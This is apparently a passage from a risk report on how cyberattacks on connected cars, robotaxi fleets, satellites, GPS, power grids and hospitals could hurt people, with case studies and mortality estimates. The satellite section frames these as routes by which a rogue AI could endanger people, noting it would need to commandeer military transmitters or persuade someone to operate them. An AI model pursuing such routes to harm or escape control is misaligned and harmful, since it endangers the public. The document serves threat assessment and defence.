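Most recent demonstrations have not reached the driving controls. In early 2026, two researchers broke into the servers of two unnamed carmakers and could unlock customers' cars and start their engines, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers*. They could not steer, brake or accelerate the cars (El Balad, 2026). Another team took over the heating, wipers and sunroof of a Volkswagen ID.4, but only from within Bluetooth range and after someone in the car had accepted a connection (Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat*). Volkswagen said its customers had never been at risk.

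Gadget's *Kaspersky exposes car takeover flaw* (2025) reports one serious exception. Kaspersky audited one manufacturer and found that attackers could have reached its connected vehicles through a contractor's systems, then changed gear or switched off the engine while the cars were moving. Kaspersky sells security products, so its warning needs confirmation, but the finding suggests that ten years after the Jeep hack, at least one carmaker still hadn't properly isolated its driving controls.

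### Remote access by manufacturers

A manufacturer that updates vehicles over the mobile network can access their systems without hacking them. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong could remotely access the system that controls the battery and power supply, so it could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

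Ruter found no way to drive a bus remotely and, according to ScandAsia, stressed that there was no evidence that anyone had misused the access. Some press reports greatly overstated the findings, and electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) corrects a German outlet's claim that the test showed 850 buses could be controlled from China. A bus that loses power on a city street is mostly a nuisance, but one that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing could endanger its passengers.

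Digital signatures protect robots from false updates, but they can't protect Ruter's buses from the manufacturer, which holds the signing key. Ruter chose to put its own barrier between the bus and the manufacturer. The Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world, so Ruter can cut that connection or delay incoming updates to inspect them. This will be harder with later models. Ruter's experts compare today's buses to a car from 2016 and expect the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and more closely linked systems.

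### Robotaxis that stopped together

The driver of a private car can brake even if the manufacturer's servers fail. In a robotaxi, onboard software does the driving, while staff at a central office monitor the fleet and give guidance when the software can't resolve a situation. Passengers' only controls are usually a door handle and a help button.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers got out by themselves, but others were afraid to because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides.

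Later accounts described more serious problems. ETNews (2026), a Korean trade paper, reported rear-end collisions and failed emergency call functions. A Chinese commentary, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), also mentions collisions and says one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, after which the cars followed a built-in rule to stop where they were. The police had not confirmed that cause, and nothing suggests an attack.

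If the commentary is right, the cars stopped as designed, but stopping on a fast road was unsafe. It would also mean that isolation, which protects a waterworks, can halt a whole robotaxi fleet, so a company that cut its cars off from a compromised server would cause the same traffic hazard as the fault did. China's draft safety standard addresses this by requiring automated cars to handle a lost connection with their own onboard systems.

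Moving out of the way isn't always safe either. In 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from General Motors' company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Hacking wasn't involved, but the accident shows that software can choose the least dangerous action only if the car's sensors detect what is around and under it.

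Remote staff are of limited use when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The surge in requests caused delays, and cars blocked junctions (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). If 400 cars requested help at the same moment and 40 staff each took 30 seconds per request, the last requests would take five minutes to resolve. Remote staff can sort out a traffic jam, but that is too slow to stop a car that is about to hit someone, so they aren't a safeguard against a sudden loss of control.

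Stranded cars can also endanger people outside them by blocking an ambulance or a fire engine. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday traffic in San Francisco and blocked streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

### How many vehicles one attack could affect

Car hacking is common. Hürriyet's *Güvenli sandığınız tuzak çıkabilir* cites the security company Upstream, which counted 494 publicly reported cyber incidents involving cars and mobility services in 2025, most of them carried out remotely. It also describes criminals who spread malware to in-car media units through the units' update mechanism. They wanted to commit advertising fraud and obtain data, and there is no sign that they reached the brakes. But they did attack through an update channel, the kind of route that worries RAND's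 researchers most.

As an invented example of the possible scale, suppose one update system serves 2 million private cars, each driven for an hour a day. On average, about 83,000 would be moving at any moment. If a false update made all of those malfunction at once and 5 per cent of the drivers failed to stop safely, there would be about 4,200 crashes.

A staged release that began with 1 per cent of the cars could cut that to about 42. The driver is the other protection in the example, but a hack can remove that protection, as happened with the Jeep's brake pedal. If the update also disabled the brakes, many more than 5 per cent might crash. A carmaker can prevent this by keeping the brake controller's software separate, so that no single update can change both the motor and the brakes.

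Robotaxi fleets are much smaller, with Waymo's at just over 2,500 cars at the end of 2025. But a larger share of the cars is on the road at any time, no driver can step in, and because they run identical software, they are likely to fail in the same way. Their onboard emergency braking therefore needs to work independently of both the central office and the main driving software.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

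When Miller and Valasek tested the Jeep, no international rule required carmakers to defend their vehicles against hackers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) now makes cybersecurity a condition of the approval a manufacturer needs to sell a type of vehicle in countries that enforce the regulation. The manufacturer must assess the risks, including those from suppliers, and test its protections. It must also monitor vehicles for attacks after sale, keep data that investigators can use, and report to the authorities at least once a year. The authorities test a sample vehicle and can withdraw approval.

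The data requirement could help show whether hacks have hurt people. An investigator who finds worn tyres after a fatal crash may never check for hacking, so the lack of documented injuries is weaker evidence that hacks have caused none in older cars that kept no security records.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to verify each software update before release and tell the owner what it changes. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the car must be undrivable until installation finishes. According to the software company itemis, a failed update must not leave the vehicle unusable. These rules deal well with careless updates, but neither regulation requires manufacturers to release updates in stages.

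In the EU, both regulations have applied to new types of car since July 2022. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the security rules have also covered types approved earlier since July 2024. Millions of older cars are still on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists 61 parties to the update rules. The United States is not one of them and relies mainly on recalls.

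### How quickly a fleet can be halted or corrected

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe" but does not set a number of days. In practice, the time a repair takes depends mostly on whether it is made on a server or in the car.

| Case | Where the correction was made | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed carmaker, 2026 | Servers | About two hours after the researchers' report |
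| Jeep, remote access | Mobile network | Two days after the regulator received the researchers' report |
| Jeep, software | Each car | 38 per cent fixed by the October 2015 report, 80 per cent by July 2016, 99 per cent by July 2017 |
| Volkswagen ID.4 | Each car | Update still rolling out after 18 months |

The Jeep percentages come from figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016 and 2017). The mobile carrier's block removed most of the danger long before owners installed the update, although it may not have reached every vehicle, according to a summary of the recall, *Chrysler (fca Us, Llc)*.

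Software flaws in brakes and steering can be the slowest to fix. Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely* reports a warning from the eSync Alliance that many brake and steering controllers can only be updated in a workshop, which could leave cars exposed for months. The alliance promotes remote updating, so it has an interest in making this argument. A brake controller that accepts no remote updates is also harder for an attacker to change, which may justify the slower repair.

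Halting a robotaxi service is quicker. Baidu confirmed that it had suspended its Wuhan service the day after the stoppage, and the Chinese authorities then stopped issuing new licences, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that they were issuing licences again by late July. But a suspension takes hours to arrange, which is too slow to prevent a collision that happens in seconds. A remote stop command also has to bring each car to the roadside. If it only stopped the cars where they were, an attacker who gained control of it could recreate what happened on Wuhan's ring roads.

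## Satellites

No publicly known satellite can injure a chosen person on the ground. A rogue AI could endanger people indirectly by disrupting the satellite signals that aircraft, ships and emergency crews depend on. Most disruptions so far have started on the ground. In February 2022, attackers cut off tens of thousands of satellite internet customers without damaging the satellite, and military transmitters now interfere with the navigation of hundreds of flights a day.

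### What a satellite can do to a person

Satellites mostly carry radios, cameras and scientific instruments. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It doesn't ban conventional weapons, but the Secure World Foundation's annual survey of military space programmes describes systems for jamming, blinding or destroying satellites, not for hitting people on the ground. The Soviet Union fired a cannon from a space station in 1975, but it was meant for defence against other spacecraft. All of this is based on public information, and a government could be hiding a weapon.

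A falling satellite could hit someone, but an attacker could hardly aim it. Small satellites burn up almost completely. A large one drops fragments, but it moves at about 7.5 km a second, so a one-minute error in re-entry time shifts the debris by about 450 km.

Satellite cameras could help an attacker find people. In the sharpest commercial images, each pixel covers about 30 cm of ground, so a person seen from above fills only a pixel or two. This resolution is enough to spot a camp or a line of vehicles but not to recognise a face. An AI could buy such images without hacking anything, but it would still need a drone or some other means of reaching the people in them.

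### The attack on Viasat

The American company Viasat sells internet access through KA-SAT, a satellite that serves Europe. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the ground network that manages customers' modems. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), staff detected a flood of malicious traffic at about 3 a.m. UTC. Over 45 minutes starting at about 4:15, the attackers' commands knocked large numbers of modems across Europe off the network and left them unable to reconnect.

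Tens of thousands of modems failed, including most of those active in Ukraine. The satellite kept working, and Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had interfered with it. Aircraft and government customers who used the same satellite through a separately managed part of the network kept their service.

The attack also cut off the satellite link that the manufacturer Enercon used to monitor and control turbines at German wind farms. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that 5,800 turbines were affected. They kept generating electricity because each turbine has its own controller. No injury is known to have resulted.

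Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days, but repairing customers' equipment took much longer. Viasat fixed some modems with over-the-air updates. A factory reset could restore the others, but Viasat often found it quicker to replace them, and had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by 30 March. Enercon had reconnected about 95 per cent of its turbines by the second half of April.

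The effect on Ukraine's defence is less clear. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, cites Ukrainian official Victor Zhora's remark about a "huge loss in communications". Zhora later said that people had misunderstood him and that the armed forces relied mainly on land lines.

Losing a satellite connection is most dangerous where people have no other way to call for help. In July 2025, a software failure took SpaceX's Starlink internet service offline in much of the world for about two and a half hours. A household with a mobile phone could still have called for help, but a remote clinic or a ship with only Starlink could not. The best protection is a backup that doesn't use the same company or satellites, such as an ordinary emergency radio.

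### How navigation and timing fail

The American Global Positioning System (GPS) works by measuring time. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver on the ground works out its distance from the satellite:

distance = speed of light × travel time

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond makes the measured distance wrong by about 300 metres. The receiver needs four satellites because it must find three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock.

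Signals from navigation satellites travel more than 20,000 km and are very weak when they arrive. Jamming drowns them out with noise, while spoofing replaces them with false signals that give a wrong position or time. The airline trade association IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) considers spoofing the greater risk because the crew may get no warning, whereas jamming is usually obvious within moments.

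Both require a radio transmitter within range of the victim, which is a serious obstacle for an AI that has only a network connection. IATA identifies armed forces as the main source of deliberate interference that affects airlines, so the AI would probably have to take control of military equipment or persuade someone to operate a transmitter.

An intruder could also try to alter the data that ground stations send to the satellites. An accident in January 2016 gives some idea of the effect. While retiring an old GPS satellite, the US Air Force introduced an error of about 13 microseconds into the time signal from several others for hours. Some telecommunications equipment raised alarms, but navigation continued normally because the error affected only the correction that converts GPS time to ordinary time. If it had affected distance measurements, they would have been wrong by about 4 km.

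Mobile networks use satellite time to coordinate their transmitters, and electricity grids use it too. When the signal disappears, a holdover clock keeps time by itself. Its error grows roughly as follows:

time error = error in the clock's rate × time since the signal was lost

Some 5G networks need their clocks to agree to within about 1.5 microseconds. The table shows how long hypothetical clocks would stay within that limit if each ran fast or slow at a constant rate.

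| Clock | Error in rate | Time until 1.5 microseconds wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple quartz | 1 part in 1 billion | 25 minutes |
| Temperature-controlled quartz | 1 part in 10 billion | About 4 hours |
| Small atomic clock | 1 part in 100 billion | About 42 hours |
| Better atomic clock | 1 part in 1 trillion | About 17 days |

A network with the second clock could keep working through brief jamming, but not through jamming that lasts a day. Holdover also doesn't help if the clock accepts a false signal before anyone notices, so equipment needs to compare the satellite time with an independent clock.

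### How often aircraft lose GPS

IATA has collected data recorded by aircraft since August 2021. The rates below count losses of signal, and one flight can have several.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The recorded rate of signal loss doubled in four years but barely rose in 2025, although late data may still increase that year's figure. IATA (2026) says that from 2023 to 2025 the rate rose by 43 per cent, while reports of jamming rose by 67 per cent and reports of spoofing by 193 per cent. Crews may have become more willing to report incidents. Spoofing may also be growing faster than the recorded losses suggest, because a receiver that accepts a false signal hasn't lost its signal.

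Counts of affected flights are harder to compare. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites an estimate of about 900 a day. But six northern European countries reported 122,600 in their region in the first four months of 2025, or about 1,000 a day, according to *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025). The two counts probably use different definitions of an affected flight.

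Interference with satellite navigation has spread beyond the edges of war zones. IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase in signal losses over Latin America and the Caribbean since September 2025. On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the Netherlands lost reliable GPS for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) counts about 50 aircraft, while UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) cites another analyst's estimate of 80. Seven aircraft approaching Amsterdam reported trouble, and all landed safely with help from controllers and backup systems.

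Interference is more dangerous when it disables a warning as well as the map, which is another common-cause failure. On many aircraft, the system that warns pilots of high ground also uses GPS, so a false position can make it sound a "pull up" alarm at a safe altitude or stay silent near a mountain. Pilots sometimes switch off the terrain warnings to stop false alarms, and Ron Hay, who heads an international pilots' federation, told Hunt he feared that crews would stop trusting the warnings.

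### Whether interference has killed anyone

An air ambulance crash in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 is the closest known case. The aircraft hit a mountain while the US military was jamming GPS in a test, and all four people on board died. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) may change, and investigators won't name a cause until their final report, expected in 2027. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, by the American pilots' association AOPA, reconstructs the flight from the preliminary findings.

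| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after midnight | The pilots report that they have lost GPS, and a controller gives them a heading |
| 12:01 a.m. | The controller asks a supervisor to have the jamming stopped |
| 12:05 a.m. | The supervisor calls the military |
| 12:07 a.m. | The aircraft's position broadcasts return to normal |
| 12:08 a.m. | The pilots say they can see their destination |
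| 12:10 a.m. | Controllers tell the military that it can resume jamming |
| 12:15 a.m. | The aircraft hits the mountain |

The controller therefore got the jamming stopped in about six minutes, eight minutes before the crash. The jamming resumed because everyone believed the pilots could land by sight. But the night was moonless, and the aircraft had turned the wrong way, towards high ground.

Three other aircraft reported losing GPS, and one of them needed extra help from the controller. John Cox, a retired airline pilot quoted in WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026), said there had to be more to the accident, because losing GPS shouldn't by itself destroy an aircraft. The airport's weather broadcast was also out of service, so the crew weren't authorised to use either of the airport's instrument approaches. The aviation authority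 had published a warning about the jamming, but AOPA says it is unclear whether the pilots knew of it. The notice gave the affected area as coded coordinates, and the pilots had less than an hour to prepare the flight.

Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the jamming "may have contributed" to the loss of navigation. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) overstates the evidence by saying the NTSB has concluded that jamming was a factor. In the same piece, Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in tests at the range, explains that some tests there involve spoofing and that the Army surrounded the range with jammers to stop the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft. A measure meant to protect those aircraft may therefore have contributed to the crash.

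The Azerbaijan Airlines crash of 25 December 2024 is weaker evidence, because something also hit the aircraft. It lost GPS over Grozny, in southern Russia, and bad weather prevented a second attempt to land. Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash* summarises the preliminary findings. After the captain decided to return to Baku, the cockpit recorder picked up two external sounds 24 seconds apart, and the first hydraulic failure came four seconds after the first sound. The aircraft crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people.

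Kazakhstan's investigators concluded that warhead fragments had presumably damaged the Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft, but they could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. The investigation was still open on 1 May 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026).

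Aviation Week's *Preventing More Deaths from GPS Interference* (2025) argues that jamming "undoubtedly" kept Russian forces from identifying the aircraft and so led them to fire. That is possible, but the published findings don't establish it. When the captain decided to fly home, he had already lost GPS, but the aircraft's controls still worked. The missile damage made the flight unsurvivable for most of those on board.

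There is no confirmed case of interference alone killing anyone. There have been near misses, including one in Idaho in 2019, when a radar controller noticed that a passenger aircraft following a GPS approach through smoke was in danger.

### Backups for navigation

An airliner that loses GPS can still fly normally. Its inertial navigation system uses motion sensors to track how far it has travelled from a known position. The error in the estimated position typically grows by a few kilometres an hour, which is acceptable over an ocean but not when landing in cloud. Pilots correct it with ground-based radio beacons, and many airports have an instrument landing system that guides aircraft to the runway without satellites.

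These backups work only where someone has kept them. In April 2024, GPS interference prevented two Finnair aircraft from landing at Tartu in Estonia. Finnair suspended flights there until June, when the airport had equipment that didn't need GPS, according to VOA's *Thousands of passenger flight signals jammed over war zones*. The passengers were safe because the crews didn't try to land without adequate guidance.

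The Department of the Interior advises pilots to check for jamming notices before a flight and to know the minimum safe altitudes along the route. If they suspect interference, they should check their position against other instruments and immediately ask controllers for headings. They may still have to fly without GPS after leaving the affected area. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. IATA also wants controllers to have automatic low-altitude warnings based on the aircraft's air-pressure reading. These warnings would still work if a false GPS signal had misled every instrument that depended on it.

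To help detect spoofing, Europe's Galileo navigation satellites began a regular authentication service in July 2025 that lets a suitable receiver check within about a minute that the navigation data is genuine. The service can't restore a jammed signal, and most airliners can't use it yet because their navigation equipment relies on GPS alone. Replacing certified equipment across the world's airlines will take years.

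### Authorised takeovers of satellites

In April 2023, the European Space Agency let security teams attack OPS-SAT, a shoebox-sized experimental satellite orbiting Earth. A team from the French company Thales gained access to the satellite's camera and orientation control system, altered the images it sent to Earth and hid the changes. The agency kept its own access throughout so it could restore normal operation.

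OPS-SAT was designed to run outsiders' software, so it was probably easier to take over than a commercial satellite. But hidden changes can also mislead operators of other satellites if they judge a satellite's condition only from its own reports, so they need an independent check, such as radar tracking. In August 2023, the US Air Force and Space Force held a similar contest in which five teams attacked Moonlighter, a small satellite built for the purpose. People carried out both exercises, and neither endangered anyone.

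Most satellites have a safe mode, in which they turn their solar panels to the Sun, switch off nonessential systems and wait for instructions. This gives operators hours or days to find a fault, provided an intruder doesn't control the ground station that sends the instructions. Recovery can still be slow. In July 2019, a fault in Galileo's ground equipment interrupted its navigation service for nearly a week, although many receivers could use GPS instead.

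### Collisions in orbit

A hijacked satellite with an engine could hit another spacecraft. In 2009, an American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided by accident at more than 11 km a second and broke into about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Nobody was hurt, because neither had a crew.

The roughly ten people who usually live on space stations are in the most direct danger. In November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test. Four years later, suspected debris damaged the window of a Chinese capsule, and its three astronauts had to return to Earth in another.

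A space station can usually move out of the way if it has several hours' warning. Many small satellites have weak engines that take days or weeks to change an orbit substantially, so ground trackers would probably notice one heading for a crewed spacecraft in time. Fragments are harder to avoid because ground radar can't follow the smallest ones.

A false update that stopped thousands of satellites from steering would be more serious for people on the ground. In 2025, Sarah Thiele and colleagues estimated that if satellites in low orbit could no longer avoid one another, a collision would become likely within days, whereas in 2018 it would have taken months. The debris could destroy other satellites over the following years, and those would take longer to replace than Viasat's modems did. Updating satellites in stages and keeping a separate way to command their engines would limit the damage.

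## Electricity, hospitals and medical devices

An attack on a power grid or a hospital can kill people indirectly, by depriving them of heating, oxygen, treatment or an ambulance when they need it. The clearest evidence comes from accidental blackouts, such as the one in Texas in February 2021, when 246 people died in a winter storm that also cut off electricity to millions. An attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025 didn't interrupt anyone's supply, but cyberattacks on American hospitals appear to have killed patients.

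### The attack on Poland's energy sites

At every moment, a power grid has to produce as much electricity as its customers use. If a power station stops, others automatically increase their output within seconds, and grid operators in continental Europe together keep about 3,000 megawatts in reserve for this. If the shortfall exceeds the reserve, automatic switches disconnect some districts to keep the rest of the grid running.

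On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large combined heat and power plant, which generates electricity and pipes the leftover heat to homes. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

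At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged control equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. Even so, losing all 30 farms at once would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time.

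The large plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Investigators found suspicious activity in its network going back to March. On 29 December the intruders tried to erase the data on its computers, but the plant's security software blocked them.

The attackers did more physical damage to production at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they stopped several controllers at about 7 a.m., which shut down a steam turbine and part of the plant's water treatment. Staff began repairs about half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of the programs, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

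Maintenance was under way at the smaller plant, so the company assumed a contractor had made a mistake, much as engineers at Petro Rabigh had blamed a mechanical fault. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that CERT Polska investigated only because of the other attacks that day, and that the analysis took more than three months. Resetting the controllers had also erased their records. Staff could restart the turbine without knowing why it had stopped, but the wrong diagnosis would have left the plant vulnerable to a second attack.

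Officials disagreed about how close Poland had come to a blackout. The digital affairs minister said it had been "very close", according to Notes from Poland (2026). Two days later, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the transmission networks had never been under threat, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). But Insurance Journal's *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties* (2026) reports that he also said 500,000 people would have lost electricity if the attacks had succeeded.

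CERT Polska didn't explain in its published findings how so many people would have lost electricity. The figure is close to the number of heating customers at the large plant, so the greater danger may have been a heating failure like the one in Lviv, but much bigger.

The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* attributes the attack to Centre 16 of Russia's security service, the FSB. CERT Polska did not say who attacked the smaller plant. None of these accounts mentions AI, although the attackers automated some of the damage.

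In December 2015, attackers opened switches at substations in Ukraine, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Engineers restored the supply by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand.

### Deaths in large blackouts

During the 2021 Texas storm, power stations and gas wells froze. Grid operators cut power to customers to prevent a total collapse, which could have taken weeks to repair. Millions of people had no power or water for days while the temperature in Austin fell as low as −14 °C, according to Community Impact (2022). Insurance Journal (2022) gives the state's final count of deaths by cause.

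| Cause of death | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 |
| Existing illness that got worse, for example without dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Hazardous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

Of the 161 people who died of cold, 125 were 60 or older. The Texas Tribune (2021) describes a 60-year-old man in Abilene who died at home. His wife said they had been without power for three days, and firefighters said it felt as cold inside as outside.

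The storm would have killed some of these people even if the power had stayed on, especially those who died on icy roads. But the official count may be too low, because a doctor who certifies a death from heart disease may not know that the patient's home was freezing. BuzzFeed News compared the deaths in Texas that week with the number expected and estimated that the storm killed about 700 people.

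The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 affected more people but was much shorter, and the weather was mild. It began at 12:33 p.m. and lasted about ten hours. The Spanish grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day. European experts traced the blackout to excessive voltage that spread from southern Spain, according to Catalan News' *April blackout was first caused by overvoltage, EU experts say* (2025).

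Officials confirmed eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout, half of them from dangers such as generator fumes and candle fires. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) looks for deaths that nobody had linked to the blackout. The study predicts how many people would have died without it, using a statistical model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 that allows for temperature, public holidays and Covid-19. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted over the three days from 28 April (95 per cent credible interval 28 to 300), 98 of them among women aged 85 and over. Portugal had no clear increase.

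Almost all of Spain's excess deaths came in the two days after the blackout. Missed care may have killed people after a delay, or officials may have recorded some deaths late. Over the whole week, the estimated excess fell to 72, and its uncertainty interval included zero. The estimate may have fallen because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, found a similar excess of 147 deaths using Spain's official monitoring system. Their interval ran from −35 to 330, so chance could explain the result. Of the 162 days they checked from the same time of year in six years, 11 had a larger three-day excess. The evidence that the blackout killed well over a hundred people in Spain is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

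The 147 deaths were an increase of 4.2 per cent. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite larger increases elsewhere, including about 11 per cent in the three days after a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019. During the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, deaths from causes other than accidents rose by 25 per cent.

Relative to population, BuzzFeed's estimate of deaths in Texas is about seven times the estimate of 167 deaths in Spain. The blackouts differed in duration and weather, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. But long outages and cold weather clearly make each other worse, because an unheated home becomes dangerous much sooner in hard frost.

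### How long backup power lasts

A power outage can endanger people who depend on electrical equipment, whatever the weather. They are safe only if the power returns or someone reaches them before their backup runs out. The times below are typical, but individual cases vary widely.

| Person at risk | Backup | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Patient on a ventilator at home | Battery | A few hours |
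| Patient using an electric oxygen machine at home | Spare oxygen cylinder | Several hours |
| Someone calling an ambulance by mobile phone | Batteries at the phone mast | Often a few hours |
| Dialysis patient | Usual gap between treatments | Two or three days |
| Hospital patient | Diesel generator | A few days, or longer with fuel deliveries |

A one-hour blackout would therefore hurt few people, but a three-day one could endanger everyone in the table. Many electricity companies keep a list of customers who rely on medical equipment so they can warn them or send help. The list is most useful if the company also keeps a copy on paper or on a computer outside its main network.

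When a hospital loses mains power, an automatic switch starts the generator. American standards require it to restore power to the most critical circuits within 10 seconds, and internal batteries keep ventilators and other equipment running until then.

A hospital's backup generator can fail at the same time as the mains. When Hurricane Sandy flooded part of Manhattan in 2012, NYU Langone's hospital lost its backup power, and staff evacuated about 300 patients. An intruder could cause a similar failure if the generator's controls were on the hospital's network. Hospitals can reduce that risk by making sure staff can start the generator by hand.

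### Deaths during cyberattacks on hospitals

Most harmful attacks on hospitals use ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Doctors may then be unable to check which medicines a patient takes or is allergic to, and nurses can't monitor patients from a central desk (SecureWorld, 2024).

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, estimated how many patients die because of cyberattacks on hospitals. They matched a database of attacks with claims from Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. They measured deaths among patients already in hospital when an attack began, because an attacked hospital turns some people away, and the patients who arrive later may be sicker or healthier than usual.

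Neprash and colleagues compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that were not attacked until at least five weeks later. These two groups are probably more alike than attacked hospitals and never-attacked ones. A bad flu season would affect both groups, so it is less likely to distort the result.

Ransomware attacks raised the chance of dying in hospital by 34 to 38 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). SecureWorld describes this as an increase from about three deaths per 100 Medicare patients to four. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital is still very unlikely.

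In a single hospital, nobody would notice such an increase. If an attacked hospital had 200 of these patients, about six would normally die, and the attack would raise the expected number to about eight. Random variation from week to week is larger than that difference. The extra deaths show up only when researchers combine data from many attacks, and even then they can't tell which patients would otherwise have lived.

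The estimate is approximate. An earlier draft put the increase at 20 to 35 per cent (Becker's Hospital Review, *Ransomware attacks might increase in-hospital mortality by up to 35%*). In 2023 the researchers calculated that ransomware attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That total leaves out most patients under 65 and anyone who died after an ambulance took them elsewhere.

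An attack on one hospital can also harm patients at others. A 2023 study led by Christian Dameff found that ambulance arrivals rose by about a third at two San Diego emergency departments while a neighbouring hospital group was recovering from ransomware. Even short delays in care may increase deaths. Krebs on Security (2019) describes research which found that road closures for American marathons made ambulance journeys 4.4 minutes longer, and that heart patients admitted to nearby hospitals on those days were more likely to die within a month. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* points out that rural patients have to travel further for care, so the danger may be greatest for them.

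WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Saira Ghafur and colleagues later found no increase in deaths at the infected hospitals, perhaps because most of the disruption lasted only about a week.

### The death linked to the Synnovis attack

Researchers can rarely link a patient's death to a cyberattack, but a London hospital trust has linked one to the attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large hospitals and many family doctors in south-east London. Criminals used ransomware against the company on 3 June 2024, and hospitals could no longer match blood to patients at the usual speed. They relied instead on type O, the safest choice when there is no time for matching. The two worst-affected trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures.

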